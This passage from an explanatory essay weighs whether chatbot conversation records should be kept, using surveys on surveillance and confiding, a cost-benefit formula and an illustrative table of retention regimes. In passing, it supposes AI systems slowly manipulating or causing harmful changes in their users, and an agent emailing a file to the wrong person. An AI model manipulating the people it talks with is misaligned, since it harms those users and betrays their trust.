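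The experiment therefore suggests that memory makes people slightly uneasy at first, not that it stops them from confiding. The conversations lasted about three minutes, and nobody mentioned courts, insurers or leaks. The stranger also promised not to judge, which may have mattered more than forgetting. Cox and colleagues stored what people wrote to both chatbots, although they did not read it, so the result reflects what people were told rather than what was kept.

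Older research on surveillance found larger effects. In 2008, the polling firm Forsa surveyed about 1,000 people in Germany, soon after the country's data retention law took effect. About half said the law would probably stop them from contacting a psychotherapist, marriage counsellor or drug counsellor by phone or email, and 11% said they had already refrained from using phones or email on some occasion. However, opponents of the law had commissioned the survey, and people often do not act as they predict. Jonathon Penney studied actual behaviour and found that views of 48 terrorism-related Wikipedia articles fell by nearly 30% after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US surveillance in 2013. Other news may have contributed to that fall, and reading about terrorism is different from confiding in an AI companion.

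The way people use chatbots now suggests a smaller effect. The donors in Zaman and Garimella's study kept revealing personal information to ChatGPT, which stores ordinary chats indefinitely. But they may not have known about the storage, and the study did not include people who avoid chatbots because of it. A widely reported leak, or a law that makes companies keep deleted chats, could change behaviour more than the terms of service have.

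### The calculation

If a rule makes someone keep a record that would otherwise not exist, it is worthwhile only if

*p* × *V* > *q* × *L* + *C*

where *p* is the chance that the record is decisive in a case, *V* is the value of deciding that case correctly, *q* is the chance that someone misuses the record, *L* is the loss if they do, and *C* is the cost of people confiding less. These are averages per user. A record counts as decisive only if the other evidence would not have been enough.

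The comparison below covers 10,000 users over ten years. One unit of loss is the harm to one person when someone misuses their entire conversation history. All the inputs are invented, and the baseline is that companies delete each conversation after replying.

A complete linked history is decisive for one of the 10,000 users. User-held transcripts are decisive half as often, because some people lose them or never come forward. Separate six-month logs are decisive a tenth as often, because they miss most of a slow change.

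At the illustrative breach risk of 1% a year used earlier, a record in the central archive has a 9.6% chance of exposure over ten years, and a message in a six-month log has about a 0.5% chance. One in 100 people whose records are exposed suffers misuse, and the loss is proportional to the share of their history exposed. For user-held transcripts, one person in 10,000 suffers because somebody reads the copy on their device. The harm from confiding less is a guess for all three arrangements.

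| Regime | Decisive cases | Loss from misuse | Loss from confiding less | Value a decisive case must have to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central linked archive, ten years | 1 | 9.6 | 5 | 14.6 |
| Separate logs, six months | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 15 |
| User-held transcripts | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 |

The six-month logs are far safer than the central archive, but they do just as badly because they provide so little evidence of slow influence. For an incident that someone notices quickly, such as an agent emailing a file to the wrong person, six months of records might be as useful as ten years. The logs would then be decisive in one case, which would need to be worth only 1.5 units. This is a good reason to require short logs for agents that spend money or send messages, but it doesn't suggest that the logs would help Marta.

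A regime can break even and still be worse than an alternative. The central archive is decisive twice as often as user-held transcripts, but its hazard is 13.1 units greater, so it is the better of the two only if a decisive case is worth more than about 26 units.

### The quantities that decide the result

Whether a case could be worth that much depends on who benefits. If it only compensates one person for a harm about as bad as having their history misused, it is worth about one unit, and none of the three regimes is worthwhile for tracing slow influence. If that person's history reveals a fault in the product that is harming thousands of other users, and the company fixes it, the case could be worth hundreds of units.

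Keeping everyone's history is harder to justify because the first few complete histories might reveal the fault, and the next 10,000 would then add little. A few thousand volunteers who agreed to have their accounts linked could supply those histories without exposing anyone else, although volunteers may differ from the people most at risk. Monthly statistics might also reveal the fault, and then fewer individual records would be decisive.

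The choice between the central archive and user-held transcripts depends heavily on how many people keep and use their copies. If user-held transcripts were decisive in 90% of the cases where the archive would be, a decisive case would have to be worth about 131 units before the archive was the better choice. At 10%, it would have to be worth about 15. Software that automatically saved a signed copy would help more than an export button that people had to remember to use.

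The table assumes that one in 100 people suffer from misuse after a breach. At Vastaamo, roughly 73% of patients reported receiving a blackmail demand. If misuse were that common after a breach of the central archive, the expected loss would be about 700 units instead of 9.6. This is close to a worst case, because a demand may do less harm than full publication. But an archive of linked, named histories would resemble Vastaamo's database more than it would most of the chatbot leaks so far.

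Small changes in how freely people confide can outweigh everything else, because they affect every user, while misuse and decisive cases affect few. If 11% of 10,000 users held something back, as in the Forsa survey, and each lost a tenth of a unit, the total loss would be 110 units. The loss would be far greater for some people, such as those who never ask for help with suicidal thoughts. Others might be better off telling a friend instead, or telling less to a system that was manipulating them. Nobody has measured whether holding back more often harms people or helps them.

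There is also no reliable estimate of how often AI systems cause slow, harmful changes in people, or how often a transcript could prove it. If this happens to one user in a million, the central archive would be decisive at most that often, and each decisive case would need to be worth about 1,460 units to offset the same hazard. If it happens to one in 1,000 and records usually prove it, the archive would be decisive up to ten times as often as in the table, and each case would need to be worth only about 1.5 units.

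The calculation also combines gains and losses that fall on different people. A woman whose chat history leaks doesn't benefit when someone else's records help win a case. Letting each user choose whether to keep records avoids imposing that tradeoff on her, but some people who opt out may later need the evidence.

Letting users hold their own transcripts reduces the hazard only if the law also makes the company delete its readable copy. If the company keeps the conversation for training, the user gains evidence, but their phone becomes one more place the text can leak from.
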